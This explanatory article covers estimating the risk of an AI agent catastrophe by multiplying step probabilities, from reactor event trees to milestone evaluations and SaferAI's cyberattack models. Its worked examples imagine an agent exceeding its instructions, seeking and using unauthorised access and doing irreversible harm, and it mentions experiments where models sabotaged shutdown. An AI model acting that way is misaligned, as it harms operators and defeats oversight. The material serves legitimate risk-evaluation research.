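# Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of its steps

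## Why an unobserved catastrophe is divided into steps

Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened by dividing it into steps. They list, in order, the events that would all have to occur for the catastrophe to come about by one particular route, which is called a chain, then estimate a probability for each event and multiply the probabilities. Nuclear engineers developed the technique in the 1970s for reactor meltdowns. Some researchers who test AI systems now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands, reading files and using other software. These researchers are concerned that an agent could do large and irreversible harm, such as wrecking a power grid, and there are no recorded cases from which to calculate a frequency.

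### What a clean record can show

People usually estimate how often something happens by counting. If an agent has a small probability p of causing a catastrophe each time it runs, an evaluator needs 1/p runs, on average, to see one, and there is about a 37% chance of seeing none in that many runs. For p = 1 in 100,000, that means an average of 100,000 runs to see a single catastrophe, and the evaluator cannot let the last step happen for real in any of them.

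So in practice the evaluator ends up with a clean record, a set of tests in which the event never occurred, and has to decide how much comfort to take from it. Suppose n runs, each independent of the others and each with the same unknown p. The probability that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives is the one for which

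(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", in which the 95% upper limit on an event's rate is about 3/n after n runs without the event. Doctors use it often. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. The rule gives 10% at n = 30, where the exact limit is 9.5%, and 30% at n = 10, where the exact limit is 26%.

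The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate could be anywhere below it. Three thousand clean runs are consistent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and also with a rate of zero. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. If each run lasts an hour, that is 34 years of machine time. A large laboratory could spread the runs over many machines, but it would also have to check 300,000 transcripts. Lowering the limit to 1 in a billion would take three billion clean runs.

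Better statistics help only to a limited extent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown. Unlike an ordinary fixed-sample limit, this bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than limits built on the standard older estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. But an agent with a failure rate of 3/n will still produce n clean runs about one time in twenty, so no method that uses only the clean record can set a limit far below 3/n at 95% confidence.

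*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that systems often receive orders of magnitude more queries after release than in ordinary pre-release testing. If a system fails in 1 of every 100,000 uses on average, a developer who runs 3,000 tests has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. At that rate, a million uses after release would produce about ten failures.

### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

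The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) faced the same problem around 1970. Its officials wanted to persuade the public that a serious reactor accident was very unlikely, but there had been too few accidents to prove it. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a March 1972 meeting between an AEC adviser and Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer the agency had recruited to do the study. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400.

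An appendix to the study, the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), states that there was too little operating experience to estimate the risk of rare accidents from accident records alone, so it uses event trees instead. The engineer starts with one event, such as a break in a pipe that carries coolant to the reactor, and lists across the top of the page the safety functions that should respond, in roughly chronological order: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping it intact. A line runs from the starting event and splits under each function, upwards for success and downwards for failure. Five functions with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 paths from left to right, and each path is one possible accident.

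Many of those paths make no physical sense. If emergency coolant never reaches the core, the core will melt and the containment will fail in any case, so that path needs no containment branch. With this kind of reasoning, the engineers reduced one illustrative tree from 32 paths to 12.

Each remaining branch then needs a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that outcome given everything earlier on the same path. The same failure can therefore have different probabilities on different paths. In an example from the appendix, one type of reactor has a single control system that starts both the removal of radioactivity and the removal of heat. If the removal of radioactivity has worked, the control system must have sent its signal, so the engineer excludes control system failure when estimating the probability that heat removal fails. If the removal of radioactivity has failed,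 the control system may be the cause, so the engineer includes it. Most of the branch probabilities came from fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts, for which some data existed. To get the probability of a given level of harm, the engineers multiplied the probabilities along each path and then added the results for all the paths that led to that level.

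Event trees are a modified form of the decision trees that business analysts draw. The engineers dropped the word "decision" because reactor safety systems run largely by themselves. That reason doesn't carry over well to an AI agent, which makes something like a decision at nearly every branch.

*The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's own historian, recounts how the study was received. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It especially criticized the executive summary for presenting very low accident probabilities without their uncertainty, and the NRC disavowed that summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The trees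 had been good at showing where the danger lay, but the headline number had done badly, and the same may be true of a multiplied figure for an AI system.

This approach needs some adjustment for AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that an engineer can break a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a modern AI system can't be divided into components this way. An evaluator can instead divide the agent's conduct into a sequence of actions. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call for both a scenario that lays out each causal step from the source of danger to the harm and an estimate of that scenario's likelihood and severity. They find that most public work on AI supplies only one of the two.

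### The chain rule and a worked example

The mathematics is short. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given that A has occurred. By definition this is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying the same step again and again gives the chain rule. For four steps it reads:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3).

This identity holds for any events, including events that influence one another, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account. Errors arise when someone uses the wrong number for a factor, such as a marginal rate (how often the step occurs overall, regardless of what happened before it) instead of a conditional probability.

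For example, a company might use an AI agent for routine server maintenance. On a given run, the agent might act outside its instructions, then look for access that nobody gave it, then obtain that access, and then use it to do irreversible harm. The probabilities in the table are made-up round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Expected cases in 100,000 runs |
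|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts outside its instructions | 1/100 | 1,000 |
| 2. Looks for access that nobody gave it | 1/20 | 50 |
| 3. Obtains that access | 1/10 | 5 |
| 4. Does irreversible harm | 1/5 | 1 |

The product of the four probabilities is 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 100,000. The method's appeal is that none of the four is very small, so an evaluator could measure any one of them in an afternoon or a week.

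Estimating each step separately takes far fewer runs, provided the evaluator can start runs partway along the chain, with the earlier steps already done. To estimate the rate of the full catastrophe to within about 30% either way (one standard error), an evaluator needs to see it roughly ten times, which takes a million runs. Errors in four separate rates accumulate when the rates are multiplied, so the same precision requires seeing each step about forty times. That takes 4,000 runs for the first step, 800 for the second, 400 for the third and 200 for the fourth, or 5,400 in all. Starting every run from the beginning would not reduce the number needed, since 100,000 full runs yield only five cases of step 3 from which to learn about step 4.

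A step may also never occur in its own tests, which leaves the evaluator with only the upper limit that the rule of three gives for its probability. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several of these limits makes the answer more pessimistic than the 95% label suggests. The product of four upper limits is therefore a cautious figure rather than a best guess.

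The same idea also works within a single response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers a technique that splits the probability of a rare output into a product of conditional probabilities. The technique uses levels of a numerical score instead of named steps, and it sets those levels as it runs.

### Capability and propensity

People who quote figures for steps like these often confuse whether a system can do something with whether it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a propensity as what a model tends to do, and notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice is among the sources that ask developers to consider propensities as well as capabilities.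 A model can have one without the other. For example, it may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but decline to do so.

In the example, steps 1 and 2 depend on propensity, since acting outside instructions and looking for access take little skill. Step 3 depends mostly on capability, and step 4 depends on both. Suppose a tester orders the agent to look for extra access, and it does so every time. This shows only that the agent can do it. If the tester uses that result as the probability of step 2, the factor rises from 1/20 to 1 and the product rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, which overstates the risk twentyfold.

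Existing tests differ in which of the two they measure. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) sorts several of them on this basis, and classes a test of scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) as a test of capability, noting that its set-up strongly nudges the model. It also discusses experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates during simple maths tasks. Follow-up analysis traced much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the wording of the prompt. If a step is defined as "acts outside its instructions", its measured rate therefore depends on how clear the instructions were.

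The opposite confusion is also possible. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that an AI system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Similarly, a low success rate at step 3 may reflect an agent that was not really trying. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats measurements of both capability and tendency as necessary for judging the likelihood of harm, and describes the science of both as being at an early stage. It adds that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

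### Attempts, campaigns and where the numbers come from

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is the chance that a single attempt, run from the start, succeeds. A campaign makes many attempts at the same chain. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With q at 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 1% for a thousand attempts, 63% for a hundred thousand, and more than 99.99% for a million. A risk estimate is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts, and two estimates can differ a thousandfold just because one is per run and the other per year.

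Finally, the factors can be measured rates or judged probabilities. A measured rate is the fraction of test runs in which a particular system took the step under particular conditions, such as 12 in 1,200. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test, and more runs will narrow the error. A judged probability is a person's considered degree of belief. For example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned judged probabilities of 40% to 95% to six premises. He multiplied them to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and raised the estimate to above 10% in May 2022.

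The chain rule works the same way on measured and judged probabilities, so the two are easy to mix. Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse ranges, such as orders of magnitude, over precise-looking single values. Touzet and colleagues complain that public attempts at estimation mostly stop at measuring what models can do, and they insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. In the running example, an evaluator could measure the first three steps in a realistic test environment. Step 4 is harder because whether real-world harm would be irreversible depends on backups, bystanders and how fast people react, and a test environment includes only what its builder put in. The 1/5 for this step would probably have to come partly from judgement, and the product would then rest on judgement too, however many test runs supported the other three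 factors.

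## Measuring each step from a prepared starting point

To reduce an estimate from a million runs to a few thousand, evaluators need to be able to start runs partway along the chain. The milestone method does this for AI agents. For each step, the evaluator prepares a state in which the earlier steps are already done and runs the agent from there several times. The evaluator then multiplies the pass rates of all the steps. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues introduced the method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) and used it on self-proliferation tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources.

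### The milestone method step by step

The evaluator first lists the milestones, which are natural subtasks that mark progress through the whole task, in the order the agent must complete them. The evaluator then prepares a state for each one. An agent built on a language model keeps most of its memory of a task in a transcript, the running text of its commands and their results, which the model reads before each new action. A prepared state therefore needs both a computer with the files, software and accounts that the earlier work would have produced and a transcript that shows that work as already done. The evaluator starts the agent from each prepared state, checks whether it passes the next milestone, and repeats the run to get a pass rate.

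*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times at each milestone. If an agent passed 6 of 10 runs at the first milestone, 3 of 10 at the second and 1 of 10 at the third, the estimate for the whole task would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.8%. Phuong and colleagues also reported an upper limit. For each milestone, they treated every pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated this on the ten results. The upper limit was the value that the product of the pass rates had a 97.5% chance of falling below. This method gives an upper limit even for an agent that fails every run at every milestone, as two models did on one of their tasks.

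The product is right only if two conditions hold. The agent must have no way to finish the task except by passing every milestone in order, and it must do as well from a prepared state as it would from the states it reaches by itself. Evaluators have handled the second condition differently. Phuong and colleagues built their states from a "golden" solution written by a human. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method with states drawn at random from the agent's own runs that had passed the previous milestone. In the older methods this idea comes from, the correctness of the answer depends on how the starting states are chosen.

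### Splitting and subset simulation

Physicists in the 1940s and 1950s wanted to know the probability that a nuclear particle would get through a thick shield. They could simulate particles one at a time, but nearly all of them stopped inside. Their solution was splitting. When a simulated particle gets into an interesting region, the computer replaces it with n independent copies, each carrying 1/n of its weight. Kahn and Mann (1957) describe this method in *Monte Carlo* and credit the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces it in print to Kahn and Harris (1951) and to work on polymers soon afterwards.

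Suppose a shield has four layers and a particle crosses each one with probability 1/10, so 1 in 10,000 gets through. A plain simulation of 1,000 particles will usually show none getting through. With splitting, the computer replaces each of the roughly 100 particles that cross the first layer with ten copies of weight 1/10. About 1,000 particles then reach the second layer, and the computer splits the survivors again after the second and third layers. About 100 particles cross the fourth layer, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Their total weight is about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 starting particles gives about 1 in 10,000.

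Kahn and Mann combine splitting with "Russian roulette" for particles in uninteresting regions. The computer drops some of these particles at random and increases the weight of the rest to compensate. The calculation therefore still accounts for every path through the shield, including those that looked unpromising to the physicist who drew the regions.

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that splitting with fixed levels is unbiased, meaning that the average of its estimates over many repetitions equals the true probability. It is unbiased because every copy starts from a state that a simulated particle actually reached, and each kind of state turns up as often as it should. The same holds in modern uses, such as the cloning of simulated turbulent flows in *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence*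 (2020).

Structural engineers have a related method, subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck presented in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It can estimate, for example, the chance that an earthquake will push the roof of a tower past a safe limit. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains the procedure plainly. The engineer simulates, say, 1,000 random earthquakes, none of which is likely to exceed the limit, and ranks them by how far the roof moved. The first level is the roof movement that the worst 100 reached, so an earthquake has a probability of about 1/10 of reaching it. The computer then makes small random changes to each of those 100, and accepts or rejects the changes by a rule that keeps the new earthquakes realistic and above the level. This builds the group back up to 1,000,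 and the worst 100 of these define the next level. If 250 of the 1,000 earthquakes above the third level exceed the safe limit, the estimate is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/4, or 1 in 4,000.

The altered earthquakes resemble the ones they came from, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 fresh ones. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* (2011) describes these dependent samples as a trade-off of the method. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, warns of a more serious problem, which is that for some shapes of the failure region the estimate does not converge to the true probability. This can happen when the cases that look closest to failure early on lead towards a minor way of failing and away from the main one.

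All of these methods multiply conditional probabilities, but they start the later runs from different states. Splitting copies states that earlier runs reached. Subset simulation makes small random changes to those states to create new ones, which is easy when a state is a list of numbers and much harder when it is a transcript of shell commands. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the milestone method that is close to splitting. The golden solution of Phuong and colleagues is a single state that the agent may never have reached, so the proof that splitting is unbiased doesn't apply to it.

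### How much precision this buys

Suppose a step has probability p and the evaluator runs it n times. The measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance, (1 − p)/(np), and its square root is the typical error as a fraction of p. When an evaluator multiplies independent estimates with relative variances r₁, r₂ and so on, the product has a relative variance of (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)… − 1. This is close to the sum of the relative variances if they are small.

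In the example of the server-maintenance agent, the four steps had probabilities of 1/100, 1/20, 1/10 and 1/5. With 1,000 runs per step, their relative variances are

0.099 + 0.019 + 0.009 + 0.004 = 0.131.

The square root is 0.36, so the estimate of 1 in 100,000 has a typical error of about 36% (37% by the exact formula). If the evaluator instead uses the 4,000 runs for whole attempts, the relative variance is about 1/(4,000 × 0.00001) = 25, and the typical error is 500%. The attempts would most likely include no catastrophe, giving an estimate of zero. A single catastrophe would give an estimate of 1 in 4,000, which is 25 times too high.

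Three quarters of the remaining variance comes from step 1, because it is the rarest. Engineers who use subset simulation avoid such rare steps. As *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains, they set the levels so that each conditional probability falls between 0.1 and 0.3, because a smaller value leaves another rare event to estimate and a larger one requires too many levels. If the evaluator could divide step 1 into two steps with a probability of 1/10 each and give each of the five steps 800 runs, the error would fall to 25%.

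Højmark and colleagues prove that if the milestones are necessary and sequential, N runs at each milestone never give a larger variance than N whole runs. Their derivation uses the approximate sum, but the result also holds for the exact formula.

The 36% error is too low if the evaluator takes the starting states from the agent's own runs. A thousand runs of step 1 produce only about ten that pass it, so all thousand runs of step 2 start from those ten transcripts. Suppose half of all such transcripts never lead to step 2 and the other half lead to it one time in ten. The average is still 1/20, but how many of the ten can lead to step 2 varies by chance. This adds about 0.1 to the relative variance and raises the error from 36% to about 48%. More runs from the same ten transcripts would not remove this added variance.

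### A test against whole runs

To check whether the low-variance estimates were also accurate, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents could complete often enough for successes to be counted directly. They used ten, four of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic or maths problems. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

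For each task, the researchers ran the agent 100 times from the beginning, with a limit of 30 messages per run, and 100 times at each milestone. The prompt told the agent to submit intermediate answers at set points. Each run at a later milestone started from a randomly chosen transcript that had passed the previous milestone, and the agent could use only the messages remaining from that transcript's limit.

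They then scored the whole runs in two ways. Under the strict score, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order. Under the other score, the agent needed only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper limit) | Whole runs: every milestone in order | Whole runs: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
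| Time a runner from the Earth to the Moon | 18% (23%) | 20% | 25% |
| Compute a Fibonacci number and use it twice | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 32% (40%) | 38% | 48% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Write a Collatz script and use its output | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% |
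| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict score, the rate from whole runs fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks, the program that the agent had to change twice. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all seven.

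On two of those seven tasks, Earth-to-Moon and Collatz, the whole-run rate exceeded the upper limit by less than two percentage points, and a rate measured on 100 runs is uncertain by about four. The gaps on the other five were wider, and on the folder task the agent succeeded twice as often as the milestones implied.

### Routes around the milestones

The strict score forces the agent to take the evaluator's route, and the other score does not. The difference between them shows how much success came by some other way:

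P(success) = P(success through all the milestones in order) + P(success by any other route).

The milestone method estimates only the first term. On the folder task, 79 of the 100 whole runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of those had passed every milestone in order, so the method's estimate leaves out about two fifths of the successes.

The researchers saw several ways for this to happen. One subtask had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a one in 12 chance of guessing correctly. In a maths problem, the milestones used kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour. Some tasks have no natural order. A programmer can fix several bugs in any order, so a milestone list that sets one order will miss most successful attempts. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because an agent sometimes solved a milestone but failed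 to submit the answer.

This error is dangerous in a safety estimate because it understates the risk. For example, an administrator might have left a password in a file the server-maintenance agent was told to read. The agent would then have no need to look for extra access and would skip steps 2 and 3. If that route leads to irreversible harm in 1 of every 50,000 runs, the true risk is 3 in 100,000, three times the chain's estimate. No number of extra runs on the four steps would reveal the missing risk.

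The Reactor Safety Study dealt with this by adding up many paths through its event trees. It could attempt a full list because a reactor has a limited number of safety systems, each with a known function. A capable agent with a terminal has far more options. Højmark and colleagues expect that as tasks become more complex, any fixed list of milestones will cover less of what an agent might do.

Russian roulette offers a partial remedy. An evaluator who stops every run that misses a milestone in effect assumes that those runs can't succeed. The evaluator could instead let one in ten of them continue to the end and count each success among them ten times. On average, this would recover the missing successes on tasks like the folder hunt. It would help little with a side route that succeeds once in 50,000 runs, because the evaluator would rarely see even one such success. Højmark and colleagues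 recommend looking at other rare-event techniques, including weighted ensemble sampling, which keeps a population of weighted runs and copies or merges them according to how far they have got.

### Expert best-of-N

Sometimes an agent fails every run at a milestone, and there is no pass rate to multiply. For these cases Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N. At each turn the model writes N possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. The more the expert has to intervene, the lower the estimate. Choosing the action in position i multiplies it by

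1/(i(i + 1)),

which is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These numbers add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as a probability distribution over positions.

The method resembles importance sampling, another technique that Kahn and Mann describe. Their example is rolling a total of three with two dice, which has a probability of 1/18. If someone loads both dice so that ones and twos come up twice as often as normal, a total of three comes up four times as often. The experimenter sees more successes and corrects for the loading by counting each success as a quarter of one. The correction factor has to be the true probability of the outcome divided by its probability under the loaded dice.

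Expert best-of-N uses a different factor, based on an action's position on the list. That position is a poor guide to how likely the agent was to make progress without help. Suppose 15 of 16 possible actions would have worked at each of ten turns. The agent's real chance of getting through all ten is about 52%, but the method counts at most 1/2 for each turn, which gives at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to the end of a task lowers the estimate. If the agent also has to print "hello world", the estimate drops by at least half while the real success rate hardly changes. The factor can also be too high. If only one of the 16 actions would have worked and it happened to be first on the list, the method counts 1/2 when the correct value is much smaller.

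Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 actions per turn and three expert-guided runs per task. The estimates ranged from 0.0% to 13.8% and bore little relation to the real success rates. The estimate for the freon task was 0.2%, but the agent got the right answer in 91% of whole runs. The estimate for the doubling task, which has eight milestones, was 0.4%, but the agent completed it 96% of the time. An estimate of 0.4% is (1/2)^8, which is the result when the expert accepts the first suggestion at eight turns in a row.

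To fix this, the same team tried having the expert count how many of ten suggested actions make progress, which gives each turn a measured rate. The results were much closer for most tasks, but the freon estimate was still only 24%. However the turns are scored, an expert who steers the agent steers it towards the solution the expert has in mind. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* warns that importance sampling can do far worse than plain sampling when there are at least two likely ways for a rare event to happen.

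### When a prepared state differs from a real one

Even with a complete list of routes, the estimate depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. For a best estimate, pass rates measured from prepared states must equal the rates in states the agent reaches by itself, while for an upper limit they only need to be at least as high. The researchers require this second condition to hold after every possible history, including what the agent remembers from earlier attempts, because an average can hide a cause that several steps share. They also state that tests from prepared states don't check the assumption.

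In the program-changing task, the estimate depended heavily on the starting point. Only seven of the first 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1% for the whole task. When the researchers started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

One of the 100 whole runs succeeded under the strict score, which does not rule out either figure. A true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about 10% of the time, and a true rate of 4.3% would produce one or none about 7% of the time. The researchers blame the low figure on the poor quality of the seven solutions. But a whole run would normally have to continue from solutions of much the same quality, so bad luck with only seven starting points seems at least as likely an explanation.

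A human solution can also raise or lower the measured rate in less obvious ways. A person who writes a transcript for step 3 of the server example will probably leave out failed attempts, so the agent starts with a clear account of which systems matter and more messages left. An agent that reached that point on its own would have fewer messages left and perhaps a mistaken idea of the network, and it might have set off an alarm that brings in a human administrator. These differences would make the measured rate too high. But the agent might also have noticed a weakness that the person writing the transcript didn't know about, in which case the measured rate could be too low.

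Starting from a prepared point can also distort the measurement of steps that depend on the agent's propensity. To measure how often the agent uses access it should not have, the evaluator has to give it a transcript in which it has already gone looking for that access. If a person wrote that transcript, the agent is continuing from conduct it might never have chosen. It might treat the earlier steps as approved and continue more readily than it otherwise would, or it might notice something wrong and stop. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues don't address this problem, because in all ten of their tasks the agent was simply trying to do what it had been asked.

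Their results also date from 2024 and come from models that developers have since replaced, on tasks of at most 30 messages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, writing in 2026 about how to certify agents from such tests, still cite these results as the evidence that milestone estimates can be too low. The argument about alternative routes applies to any model, but the size of the error surely varies between models, and a more capable agent probably has more routes available.

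An evaluator can test the transport assumption wherever the agent passes a step often enough. In the server example, about ten of the first 1,000 runs would pass step 1. The evaluator could run step 2 from those ten states and again from a human-built state, then compare the two success rates. About 50 of the 1,000 runs of step 2 would pass and supply starting points for step 3, and the evaluator could continue this way down the chain without any human-built states. At the first step the agent never passes, the evaluator has to build the next starting state and has no real one to compare it with.

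## What the multiplication assumes: conditional probabilities and independence

The milestone method gives the evaluator conditional probabilities, at least when the prepared states resemble real ones. Most published scores for AI systems come from benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark usually measures one skill by itself, regardless of what would have to happen before an agent could use it, so its score is a marginal rate. The chain rule always works with conditional probabilities, but a product of marginal rates is guaranteed to be right only if the steps are independent.

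### How a benchmark score slips in

Two steps A and B are independent if P(B | A) = P(B), meaning that B is just as likely after A as it is overall. When they aren't independent, the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B) multiplied by P(B | A)/P(B).

Suppose an AI agent attacks a company in two steps. It gets into the network, then moves from the first computer to others. An evaluator builds 100 test networks and tests the agent on each step separately in all of them, starting it inside the network for the second step. The results in the table are made up.

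| Test networks | Number | Agent gets in | Agent moves on when started inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly maintained | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Well maintained | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 30 |

The two scores are 20% and 30%, and their product is 6%. But the agent gets into only the poorly maintained networks, and there it nearly always moves on. The whole attack works on 18 of the 100 networks, so the true rate is 18%, three times the product. The 30% score is too low for this purpose because it includes the 80 networks that the agent could not enter.

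A benchmark score can also be too high if the test, like some prepared states, leaves out an alarm that a real intruder would have set off, so an analyst who multiplies benchmark scores can't assume the result is cautious.

In this example, the evaluator could correct the error by counting the second step only on the 20 networks that the agent entered. That gives a rate of 18 in 20, so the probability of completing both steps is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The correction is possible because both tests used the same networks. If the rates came from two separate benchmarks with different tasks, the analyst could not match one set of results to the other.

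### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to multiply step probabilities for AI risk comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it published nine models of cyberattacks in which people use AI as a tool. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage per year in each scenario as

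number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists, through ransomware attacks on small and large companies, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. To break down the probability of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Impact. They included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The attacker must therefore succeed at every included tactic, so the probability of success is a product of one probability for each tactic.

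The team acknowledges that this is an approximation, since a real attacker may use tactics that help but aren't essential. Even in such cases, a single zero makes the whole product zero. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each pathway needs its own justification for that restriction.

The team then had to connect these probabilities to what AI systems can do. They chose two of two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the model, an AI system's score is the hardest task it can solve. No data connect that score to success at a tactic, so the team asked experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the questions: if a certain task is the hardest coding task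 an AI can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that AI could develop a certain type of malware?

Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions in a Delphi study, a procedure in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

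### The Bayesian network and the sampling

The team put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. For each node, the analyst supplies a probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is the product of these conditional probabilities. This is the chain rule with some of the conditions dropped, so every missing arrow is an assumption that one quantity makes no difference to another once the parents of the second are known.

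In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark score is a parent of the tactics and of quantities such as the number of attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI risk partly because an analyst can enter new evidence at one node and update the probabilities at all the others. Murray and colleagues note that SaferAI's networks can't do this in full because they contain too few probabilities to work out, for example, how likely one tactic is to succeed given success at another. The networks can still calculate the overall probability of a successful attack, which was the main aim.

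The team combined the experts' answers using Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a curve fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the total. Using only one expert per calculation affects the result. If one expert gives two tactics a 10% chance each and another gives them 50% each, averaging first gives 30% for each tactic and a product of 9%. Multiplying first gives 1% for one expert and 25% for the other, and an average of 13%, which correctly represents an even mixture of their views.

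This handles differences between experts but not uncertainty shared across a single expert's answers. An expert who has underrated AI at one tactic has probably underrated it at others too. The method doesn't account for the correlation between those errors, so the range of possible totals is probably too narrow.

### What the models gave

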